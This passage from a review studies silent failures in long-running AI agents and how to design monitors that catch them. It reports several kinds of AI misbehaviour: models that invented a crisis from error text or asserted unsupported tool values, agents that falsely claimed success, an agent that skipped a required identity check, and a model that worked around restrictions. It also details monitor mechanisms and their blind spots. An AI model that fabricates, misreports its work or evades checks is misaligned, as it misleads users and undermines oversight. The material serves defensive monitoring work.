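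Wu included an incident if it reached production, continued for a time while every automated indicator looked normal, and ended with a full written analysis. Twenty-two incidents qualified between April 9 and June 2. Some contained more than one silent failure, and Wu counted at least 28 failures in total.

### Five ways for an error to stay hidden

Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

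| Class | Incidents | How the error stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Correct code behaves differently on the production machine |
| Wrong assumption | 4 | The code and its tests share a false belief about the system |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | A component discards the error or strips out its cause |
| Fabrication | 4 | A later step turns bad input into plausible output |
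| Omission or blind instrument | 8 | Someone skips a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the problem |

The script that monitors the other jobs stopped working for seven days because of an environment fault. A text tool on the Mac aborted on an invalid character, and the script's strict settings then made it exit. The developers had worked on Linux, where the equivalent tool is more tolerant. No other program checked whether the monitor was still running.

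In one of the wrong-assumption incidents, a function looked for the list of jobs in three places, but the deployment process had put it in a fourth. The function ran without the list for five days and wrote a line about this to its log, which nobody read. The tests passed because their sample files followed the same wrong layout.

In the diluted error case, a digest failed two evenings in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The main model provider had failed, and daytime jobs had used up the free quota of the fallback provider. The fallback provider's reply contained the cause, but one component wrapped the reply in a generic 502 error, the next never read the error's body, and the last kept only the code and a short label. As a result, the alert Wu received contained nothing to act on.

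In the longest incident, which lasted 60 days, backups to an external drive failed with a permission error. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. macOS was denying both the scheduled jobs and Wu's diagnostic tools access to the drive. The tools returned empty output, which the diagnosis scripts recorded as normal. The macOS audit log finally showed the denials.

### From an error message to an article

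The fabrication incidents show how an overt fault can become a silent failure. In the clearest case, a nightly job had a model extract findings from about 290 notes and then combine them:

1. A malformed character in a note cut off a request, and the system rejected the request with an HTTP 400 error.
2. The logging function wrote this error to the same output channel from which the calling script collected the model's findings.
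3. The script therefore saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a finding.
4. A second model call, with instructions to look for connections across fields, received these strings and produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The crisis was invented, and the real attack on Hugging Face came later, in July. A search for errors would have found the fault at step 1, but by step 4 the error text had become ordinary input, and every component from then on completed its work normally. The most important repair was adding a single redirection to the script to send log messages to a separate channel.

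In another incident, the system stored a monitoring alert in the chat history as an ordinary assistant message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked about something unrelated, and the model responded with instructions to change a macOS security setting. A third digest announced the public release of a software version that existed only in an internal list of changes. The fourth fabrication came from a script. When the model call for a weekly review failed, the script assembled leftover headings into something that looked like a review and recorded that a model had written it.

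A controlled experiment suggests that the missing error status matters. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that never returned a usable value. An answer counted as dishonest if it asserted a value the result could not support or invented a reason for declining. When the tool returned an error status, none of 172 answers was dishonest. When it returned the status "ok" with a missing, outdated or garbled value, 19% were, rising to 45% when the value had been replaced by "[REDACTED]".

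Sethi and colleagues then required the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded before it answered. This cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% across all fault types. Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a usable one.

### How long the failures lasted and who noticed

Wu reports that failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent happened to save a note under a filename that the software reserved, `HEARTBEAT.md`. Any text in that file triggered an instruction for the model to reply with only an acknowledgment code if nothing needed attention, and the messaging gateway removed the code before delivery. The user got no answer to any message, even though every component worked as designed. Wu also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed,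 so 13 hours is not a strict minimum.

According to Wu, how long a failure stayed silent depended on how far it was from anything being observed, not on how complex the code was. The examples fit this explanation, but Wu doesn't measure complexity, so it remains an interpretation.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output as its user and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. The automated defences, which grew to 4,286 unit tests and 827 checks of the system against written rules, reported no problem during most of the incidents.

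Those totals date from June 11, after the last incident. Wu added checks in response to incidents, so fewer checks existed when most of the incidents happened. Because of a misnamed field, 67 checks had also run no code for months while passing every time. The 70% is a rough share with no published count. The near-zero share for tests results from how the incidents were selected, because a fault that a test caught never became a silent incident.

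Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have caught them. None could have done so fully, and two could have given a partial warning. In 13 of the 15 cases, checks added afterwards would block at least half of the faults of the same kind. In 12, the original checks missed the fault because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system.

### Replacing part of the human reader

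In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) built an automated observer that reads the assistant's output every morning and looks for fabrications. Wu first labelled 24 incidents by whether such an observer could have seen them. Only 3 were fully visible and 5 were partly visible. The other 16, like the failed backup, left no misleading text to read.

The observer starts with five fixed rules, each derived from a past incident. They look for:

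- error codes or retry messages in text meant for the user
- confident phrases such as "research shows" attached to blogs or social media
- exact phrases from earlier fabrications
- claims that two things are essentially the same, without a required label for the strength of evidence
- repeated filler, or headings with nothing under them

If a rule fires, an LLM judge reads the text and decides whether it is a fabrication. The judge has to quote its evidence, and a program discards a verdict of fabrication if it finds none of the quotations in the text.

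Wu tested the rules alone on 14 sample texts.

| Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|
| 6 fabrications from past incidents | 6 |
| 4 legitimate texts | 0 |
| 4 fabrications of kinds for which no rule existed | 0 |

For each of the six known fabrications, Wu also switched off the observer's rule meant to catch it. Each fabrication then went undetected, so the rules were responsible for catching them. This was worth confirming after the 67 empty checks.

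The perfect detection score is close to guaranteed because Wu wrote the rules from these same incidents. The false alarm result is also weak evidence, since a detector that flagged half of all legitimate texts would still have a one in sixteen chance of flagging none of the four tested. The last row is the most informative: the rules missed every new kind of fabrication, including an invented conference acceptance.

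Wu suggests that the judge might catch such cases. In normal operation, though, the judge runs only after a rule has fired, so it would never see them. Its accuracy also has not been measured. It may not do well here, since *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that LLM judges take an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it completed the task.

### A deployment under rules fixed in advance

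Wu first ran the observer in "shadow" mode, where its verdicts appeared in a report but had no other effect. Turning it on fully would let it lower quality scores and send alerts. Wu wrote down the conditions for doing so before looking at the shadow data, because developers can easily talk themselves into trusting their own detectors. There had to be no unresolved pattern of false alarms, the cost had to be negligible on days without alarms, and the observer had to have either made a correct detection or raised no alarms.

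On its first day in production, the observer raised a false alarm by classifying repeated star ratings as filler, an error that would have recurred daily. Wu fixed the rule, and the observer then raised no alarms in 26 days of shadow mode. Wu switched it on fully on July 25, and it raised no alarms in the next 12 days of the analysis.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = correct alarms / (correct alarms + false alarms)

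With no alarms, this is 0/0, so Wu reports it as undefined rather than perfect. By October 5, another 56 daily records had accumulated, still without an alarm. The live record therefore suggests that false alarms are rare, but it contains no detections, so nobody can tell whether the observer missed faults or there were none to find.

The rules set in advance have weaknesses. No outsider reviewed them, and a detector that never fires because it is broken would still meet the condition of raising no alarms. The paper's summary says Wu fixed the analysis plan before the full deployment began, but its detailed account dates the plan to July 31, six days after the switch, and says nobody had read the data by then.

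### The observer's own failures

During its development, the observer produced what Wu counts as ten silent failures.

| What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| It looked for the job list in the wrong places, scanned three disabled jobs and never published its scores | Its own report mentioned an outdated warning, which a person traced |
| It read the first 2,000 characters of a sound text and reported the text as cut off | A person checked the original |
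| Trial runs saved their scores in the production record | Code audit |
| Its own tests added invented failures to the production record for about two months | Wu collected the data for the decision to switch it on |
| Its launcher never loaded the setting that would switch it on | Wu checked the switch before using it |
| Once on, its verdicts arrived too late to affect scores, though reports stated that they did | Code audit the next day |
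| When the judge rejected an alarm, its confidence in the rejection appeared as confidence in the alarm | Code audit |
| If it could not write its daily report, it recorded the status "ok" | Code audit |
| It twice accused a working filter for repeated links of failing | A person doubted its report |
| It did not recognize several failure codes that the jobs use | Code audit |

Wu seems to have found four of these faults (the unloaded setting, the reversed confidence, the false "ok" and the unknown failure codes) before they caused a failure. The first entry looks like the missing job list from the earlier study, so the ten and the 22 overlap. Even so, the list shows that a monitor can fail in the ways it was built to catch. It took a person or an audit to establish each problem, although the observer's own report gave the first clue to one. Wu's first draft listed only eight, and Wu later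 found an eleventh, which was that the observer had been reading only the last run for sources that run several times a day.

### What one system's record can support

Wu's corpus includes only failures that someone eventually noticed. The follow-up describes one that the original study missed. For about five months, two jobs passed the wrong options to the program that stores notes. The program discarded the content, saved the name of an option in its place and reported success. It had created 327 such notes by September 28, when Wu found the problem because an unrelated query returned a count of zero. The failure must have begun around late April, so it was under way during the original study and lasted far longer than the 60-day maximum reported there.

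The same two collaborators built the system, analysed and classified its failures, and wrote both papers. No one labelled the failures independently. Wu acknowledges this and does not claim that the frequencies apply to other systems. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive owner. If users only skimmed their digests, the share would probably be lower and failures would go unnoticed for longer.

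*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) reports on the memory system of a coding agent used on one project. From July 2 to August 30, its scripts ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times, with no silent failures among the kinds Helwig had listed in advance. Each script writes a record before it starts work, so a later check can detect a missing run. The absence of silent failures is a weak result, however, because the 85 are by definition the failures that left a record. Their timing is more useful. All but one occurred in the first three weeks, which suggests that some of Wu's incidents may reflect a new system that was changing quickly.

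Studies of many systems are broader but provide a different kind of evidence. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks. These were security flaws in code that passed its tests, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common Wu's kinds of failure are. Wu's two papers are best read as evidence that those failures occur and of how they happen.

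### Silent faults beneath the agent

Many agents reach their models through a gateway, a program that distributes requests among several model providers. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five faults in this layer. Three caused visible failures, such as a request counter that stuck at its limit and locked users out. The other two returned HTTP 200, the code for success, while corrupting the data.

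One silent failure affects models that request several tool calls at once. The model's reply arrives in pieces, each with a number that shows which call it belongs to. The gateway LiteLLM numbered every piece 0 when it relayed replies from Ollama, a program for running models locally. The receiving software therefore joined the arguments of separate calls into one invalid string, such as `{"path": "a.rs"}{"path": "b.rs"}`, and saved it in the conversation history. An explicit error appeared only on the next turn, and it led developers to suspect a network problem.

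The other fault corrupted conversation histories. Requests running at the same time shared one store of message histories. Each request read a history, waited for the model and then wrote its version back, so a slower request could overwrite a turn that a faster one had added. Nearly all conversations kept their context when 5 ran at once, but only about 28% did when 100 ran at once. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault because they were already measuring whether the assistant stayed consistent from turn to turn. A trace that recorded the exact input to each model call would also have shown the missing turns.

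This second fault was in Pandey and Singh's own test software, though they argue that any gateway that stores conversation histories could have it. They conclude that the most severe failures in this layer are silent, but five examples, chosen partly from their own work, can't establish that. Their catalogue lists no changes in a model's behaviour, such as those caused by a provider quietly switching to a smaller version. This doesn't show that such changes are rare, because they included only faults whose cause they could trace in full, and outsiders can rarely do that for a provider's model.

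## Designing a monitor for long-running agents

An operator who runs agents for months can't rely on a user noticing an odd digest or a developer noticing a strange count. A monitor has to find faults without waiting for a complaint, and no single kind of check can find them all. Some faults leave a direct signal in the trace, some show up only in comparison with normal runs, and some can be identified only with a policy or fact from outside the trace.

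| Check | Faults it can find | What it needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Errors, timeouts, repeated calls, missing answers | Statuses, durations, call arguments | Partly measured |
| Validation of values on entry | Malformed or outdated tool results | Expected format and maximum age | Measured for format |
| Comparison with normal runs | Delays, oversized outputs, unusual behaviour | Many recent successful runs | Measured |
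| Rules from the agent's instructions | Skipped steps, forbidden actions | The instructions and message contents | Measured |
| Fresh check of the environment | False claims of completion, stale values | A source that the agent did not use | Measured on narrow tasks |
| LLM judge | Drift from the goal, unsupported claims | Message contents | Measured |

"Measured" here means measured on a benchmark. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 355 papers and found that controlled evaluations are common, but evidence from sustained operation is more limited. The recommendation to combine all six checks follows from the separate results.

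### Fixed rules

The rules that take the least compute flag every span with an Error status (not only root spans), every call that exceeds its tool's time limit, and every series of identical calls that exceeds a set length. Each tool needs its own limits, since a healthy run may poll a queue more than a thousand times.

Another rule can check whether a run ended properly. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested one that takes five lines of code and flags a run only if its last step is empty or a bare tool call. It caught all seven runs in which an agent had stopped without an answer, which Dubey's statistical monitors had missed. It would not catch an agent that gives up with a polite message.

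### Checking values and actions before they take effect

A wrong value that enters the message list usually stays there, so the harness should check each tool result before the model receives it. Dubey compared each result with the forms its tool can return. The check raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with injected corruption, nearly always within one step.

Checking form alone misses the other 54%, and it would also miss the furniture dealer's stale price. If the tool returned the date of its price list, a rule that rejects any list dated before today would catch the error. Developers have to add such rules for each tool, and Dubey's figures don't cover them.

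*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that harnesses validate tool outputs, shorten long ones, convert errors to a standard format, and retry temporary failures before reporting them to the model. Shortening outputs and converting errors can destroy evidence. A shortened result may lose the date that shows a value is stale, and in Wu's assistant, a component that standardized an error discarded its cause. The harness should therefore log the original result before processing it.

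A monitor can also check actions before they run. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that does this for shell commands. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. When the program could abstain on uncertain cases, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% at the same detection rate, but it judged fewer commands.

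Althoubi also found that the format of a file edit determines whether a mistake is overt or subtle. When a file's lines had shifted by one, edits that gave a line number corrupted the file 99.1% of the time without raising an error. Edits that quote the text to be replaced fail visibly if the text isn't there. An editing tool that located the quoted text and verified the match made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials.

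### Comparing a run with many normal ones

Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same agent on the same task often end differently, so a monitor should compare a new run with the spread of many normal runs. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) did this for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures.

Their monitor gives each step a score S for how much it differs from steps in successful runs, based on signals such as the number of tokens, changes on the screen, and phrases like "going in circles". It adds these scores up over time:

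W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + S(t) − 0.5)

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 4 and every step scores 0.9, each step adds 0.4 to W and the alarm comes at step 10, even though no single step looks alarming. An ordinary step, with a score below 0.5, lowers W.

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, which are much easier to collect than labelled failures. They chose it so that, with 95% confidence, the share of successful runs that raised an alarm would stay within a set limit. With a limit of 10%, the monitor caught 42% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. It raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. Raising the limit to 20% increased the share of failures caught to 56%.

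Much of this signal exists because failing runs tend to be longer. Counting tokens alone caught 34% and 38% of failures at the same two limits. The monitor did poorly on failures that happen quickly and quietly, and it can't correct an agent's false belief about its task.

The baseline also has to match the agent. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs of one model and applied it to another model with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs at close to chance (an AUROC of 0.527). Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885. A team should therefore collect a new baseline whenever it changes the model, and probably after large changes to the prompt or tools. Old and new versions may run side by side during an update, as Ge and colleagues report of Anthropic's Claude Research system. Each version then needs its own baseline.

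### Rules from the agent's own instructions

A customer service agent may have instructions to verify a caller's identity before changing an account. If it skips that step, the trace can look normal and the account can still end up correct. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that finds such violations by extracting rules from the agent's instructions.

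AgentPex works in three stages:

1. It converts the trace into a standard form with the instructions, the tool descriptions and the messages.
2. A language model lists the rules that the instructions state explicitly. They cover the agent's replies, the order of actions, forbidden sequences of tool calls, and the arguments each tool accepts. From the user's request, a model also predicts which calls the task requires and how it should end.
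3. LLM judges score the trace from 0 to 100 on each group of rules.

For one airline agent, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of actions. The overall score is

min(lowest score in a critical group, weighted average of all groups)

so a run that scores 30 in a critical group gets at most 30 overall, however well it does elsewhere.

Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are now old models. GPT-5 mini did the extraction and judging. The benchmark scored 58 of the Claude runs as fully correct, but 48 of those broke at least one procedural rule.

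Most of these violations were minor. For example, Claude broke its instructions 449 times, in 128 of its 140 runs, by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. But in seven cases o4-mini changed accounts without the required identity check, which a company would want to know about.

AgentPex was less useful for finding runs that ended badly. The score for replies separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.680, and flagging every run that scored below 65 caught 48% of the failures. This is unsurprising because an agent can follow every rule and still leave the wrong value in a database, and the trace may not show that mistake.

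Annotators manually checked 13 violations that AgentPex reported and found no false alarms. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they could see AgentPex's verdict and the cases came from only one of the three domains. AgentPex can also count one mistake twice when similar rules end up in different groups.

Checking a trace took nine model calls, 139 seconds and about two cents on average. A team could afford to do that after every run, but it is too slow to do before every action. Sharma and colleagues suggest separating rules a program can check from those that require judgement. A harness could then enforce a rule such as "verify identity before changing an account" in code, while a judge assesses the tone of a reply.

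### Fresh checks and the judge's remaining work

A program can often check the numbers in an answer without using a model. Dubey wrote one that recomputes a stated total from the tool results the agent received. It caught 60% of failures, or 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every required call, and it raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% of the failures and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. On 120 later runs, Dubey's program caught 54% of failures without the added check and 93% with it, again with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

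These tasks had a known set of required calls and a total to recompute, which many tasks lack. The program also doesn't check whether the tool results are correct, so it would approve the dealer's quotation, which follows correctly from the stale price.

A fresh check has to read the environment by a different route from the one the agent used. For the dealer, that means reading the current price list directly instead of calling `get_price` again. If an agent says it cancelled a booking, the monitor can look up the booking. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* recommends reserving such checks for higher-stakes uses. The checks need access to the company's systems, and someone has to write one for each kind of task.

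An LLM judge can then look for faults that these checks don't cover. In Dubey's tests, a judge using Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. It found every case where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted tool results. The statistical monitor complemented the judge by finding every case with corrupted tool results in the same data.

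A judge may not be the best way to detect false claims of success from text. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, simple classifiers based on word frequencies caught four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge when people could review the same number of cases from each method. These classifiers need labelled examples from the same kind of task, which a new deployment won't have.

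### When to check

The following loop puts the checks in order. The interval of ten steps is arbitrary.

```
checkpoints = [save_state()]
while not finished:
    action = agent.next_action()
    if breaks_rule(action) or (irreversible(action)
                               and not fresh_check(action)):
        action = person_decides(action)  # approve, replace or stop
    result = run(action)
    log.add(action, result)
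    alarms = fixed_rules(log) + validate(result)
    if steps_since_review() >= 10:
        alarms += compare_with_normal_runs(log) + judge(log)
    if alarms:
        respond(alarms, checkpoints)
    else:
        agent.receive(result)
        checkpoints.append(save_state())
final_checks(log, environment)
```

Lightweight checks run at every step because some runs end soon after the first error. In one external collection of failed runs that Dubey examined, 61% ended within three steps of it. A monitor that needs many steps to gather evidence can't catch these failures. The loop keeps several checkpoints because a fault may predate the latest one.

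Some checks can run before the agent changes anything. The desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues monitored began each task by inspecting the computer without changing it. At this step, the agent refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones.

The judge reads a series of steps because each action can look acceptable on its own while the sequence breaks a rule. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a monitor, which the company introduced internally after a long-running model worked around restrictions. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions so far and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. In replays of earlier cases, OpenAI's new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It published no detection or false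 alarm rates, so outsiders can't compare this monitor with the others.

### How false alarms add up

A monitor with reasonable error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose that 5% of runs are faulty and that a monitor detects 60% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 runs:

- 50 are faulty, and the monitor flags 30 of them.
- 950 are clean, and the monitor flags 95 of them.

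Only 30 of the 125 alarms (24%) are true, and the monitor misses 20 faults. The same effect makes benchmark results look better than they would in use. At the rates Kumar and colleagues measured with the 10% limit, about 61% of alarms would be true on their benchmark, where a fifth of runs failed, but only 25% would be true if 5% of runs failed.

A second check on the flagged runs can reduce false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, 27 true and about 10 false alarms remain, so 74% are true, but the monitor misses three more faults. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag the same unusual but harmless runs, the second check would remove far fewer false alarms.

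Long runs create another problem because they contain many checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance that 200 checks raise at least one false alarm in a clean run is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

or 87%. Checks within a run are rarely independent, though. If one slow server triggers ten delay checks, they tend to fire together. With 20 groups of ten checks that always fire together, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If all 200 always fired together, it would be 1%.

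Dependence between checks doesn't change the average number of false alarms, which is two per clean run in each of these cases. With the 20 groups, most clean runs have none and the rest average about eleven. A monitor should therefore combine alarms with a common cause into one report. If checks tended to fire in different runs instead of together, the share of clean runs with a false alarm could exceed 87%.

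A team that wants no more than 10% of clean runs to raise an alarm can limit each of the 200 checks to a false alarm rate of 0.05%. The 10% limit holds even if the checks depend on one another, because the chance of at least one alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. Hard rules and exact calculations can plausibly achieve a rate of 0.05%. An LLM judge with a 5% false alarm rate far exceeds it, which is a reason to run the judge rarely.

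### Monitoring one run, many runs and the system's structure

Some faults affect every run in the same way, so no run looks unusual. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) studied monitors of three scopes on an unfinished system for auditing company accounts. They generated a set of ten accounting documents for each of 120 fictional companies. The system processed all 120 clean sets, plus versions of 100 of them with one injected error each, such as a wrong total or an impossible order of dates, for a total of 220 runs.

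The system had two known defects. The extraction component treated every document as an invoice, and the comparison component never received any other documents to compare.

| Scope | What the monitors examine | Findings | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-run | Documents and stages in one run | 10,136 | Mostly the invoice format applied to other documents |
| Cross-run | One run compared with all the others | 97 | Unusually incomplete extraction or unusual timing |
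| Structural | Expected documents compared with processed ones | 220 | Ten missing documents in every run |

The monitors also differed in how much their number of findings varied between runs. Boston and colleagues measured this by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. The main within-run monitor averaged 45.7 findings per run with a standard deviation of 1.0, a ratio of 0.02, which suggests a defect that affects every run alike. The ratio for the cross-run monitors was 1.25, because most runs had no findings and a few had one or two.

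Boston and colleagues acknowledge that the structural monitor's result came from the simulator. The ten "missing" documents were hidden files created by macOS that the simulator had counted. The monitor correctly reported a mismatch, but the fault was in the test, not the audit system.

None of the monitors distinguished the runs with injected errors from the clean ones. Boston and colleagues conclude that the integration defects masked the errors. The extractor produced the same large amount of bad data whatever a document contained, and the comparison component passed everything. These defects probably explain part of the result. But the monitors measured things such as completeness, confidence and timing, which a wrong invoice total need not affect, so the errors might have stayed hidden even in a working system. Repairing the defects and repeating the test would have settled the question,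 but Boston and colleagues didn't do this.

They also sorted the findings by severity, which sent 243 of the 10,453 to people and the rest to automatic tracking. Of the 243, 220 came from the hidden files. The extractor's defect made the system nearly useless, but it generated only findings rated "marginal", so none of them went to a person. Severity should therefore depend on patterns across findings as well as on each finding alone. A check that fires in every run should get one prominent report, as should Claude's habit of writing and calling a tool in the same message.

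### What to keep from long traces

A monitor doesn't need every token of a run that lasts for weeks, but an investigator may later need one that seemed unimportant. A practical compromise is to keep a short line for every step and the full content for selected ones. Nobody has tested which selection works best for months of operation. The failures in earlier sections suggest keeping:

- the exact input to each model call, stored once and referenced when it repeats
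- the source, date and version of every value that the agent relies on
- full results for steps near an alarm or an irreversible action
- the instructions, model, code and settings in use
- a random sample of complete runs without alarms, as a baseline and to look for missed faults

With the random sample, the judge also reads runs that no rule has flagged, unlike the judge in Wu's assistant.

Where the harness collects the log also affects what it can record and how easy it is to tamper with. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues distinguish logging built into the agent's software from interception at its boundaries, such as the gateway between the agent and its tools. Built-in logging can record plans and internal state. Interception needs no access to the agent's internals, and the resulting log is harder to tamper with if the agent can't write to it. A team can use both and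 treat a tool call that appears in only one log as a warning.

### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response to a fault is to retry, which works for a temporary timeout. Retrying fails if the agent keeps the wrong assumption that caused the fault, as Magentic-One's orchestrator did when it made new plans.

A better response removes the wrong value and everything the agent derived from it. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let it continue. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for a control that only resampled. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. To Dubey's surprise, the most effective feedback named the failed check but gave the agent no values.

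Another option is to bring in a stronger model. When alarms from the monitor by Kumar and colleagues triggered help from Claude Opus 5, the number of fully solved tasks rose from 290 to 305 out of 361.

In their survey of agent operations, Wang and colleagues report an experiment that measures the contributions of repair, detection and localization separately. They built 32 small tasks, such as processing a refund or recovering from an incident, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they changed one decision, for example by making the agent choose the wrong order or skip a policy check. They left the other 24 unchanged. Some mistakes were permanent because every change to an order left an audit record that the agent could not delete.

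The table shows the percentage of runs that met each condition as Wang and colleagues added one function at a time.

| Setting | Correct final state | No unsafe action | Both | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 8.0 |
| Repair after the run | 99.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.1 |
| Detection during the run | 97.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 12.5 |
| Localization of the faulty step | 100.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 11.2 |

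Repair after the run corrected nearly every final state but could not undo any of the unsafe actions. Detection during the run reduced the number of runs with an unsafe action from 48 to 12. In those 12, the agent took an irreversible action before the monitor's next check. More frequent checks might have stopped some of these actions, but only a check before an action can reliably prevent it.

Localization improved two more runs and made none worse. This gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.50), because two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. Localization also shortened runs by another 1.2 steps on average.

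The detector found all 72 faulty runs and raised no alarm in the 24 clean ones, and the localizer identified the right step every time. These faults were probably easy to recognize, since detectors do much worse on other benchmarks. Interrupting a run early will therefore probably help less with a realistic monitor, which will miss some faults and interrupt some correct work.

### Testing the monitor

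A team can measure its own monitor by causing faults on purpose, in a sandbox where the agent can't do real damage:

1. Choose faults from past incidents and from each row of the table of checks, including wrong values that look plausible.
2. Fix the thresholds before the test.
3. Run each task with and without the fault, several times, and confirm that the fault really occurred.
4. Record how many faults the monitor detects, how many clean runs it flags, and how many steps pass before the alarm.
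5. Check whether the response prevented the harm and left the clean runs intact.
6. Switch off each check in turn, as Wu did with the observer's rules, to confirm that it is responsible for the detections credited to it.

A team needs many clean runs to show that a monitor's false alarm rate is low. If the monitor raises no alarms in n clean runs, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Dubey's recalculation program raised none in 127 clean runs over two tests, so its rate could be as high as about 2.3%. To show that a check's rate is below 0.05%, a team would need about 6,000 clean runs without an alarm.

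A monitor that detects injected faults may still miss natural ones. Dubey's statistical monitors detected many injected faults but caught only one of three fabrications that agents produced on their own. Without recalibration, they ranked natural failures no better than chance. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a team should still add every real incident to its test set and report results for injected and natural faults separately.

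The test should also continue after deployment, because a monitor can stop working without anyone noticing, as Wu's did for seven days. Operators can send a harmless known fault through the live system at regular intervals and confirm that the alarm reaches the person on duty and explains what to do.
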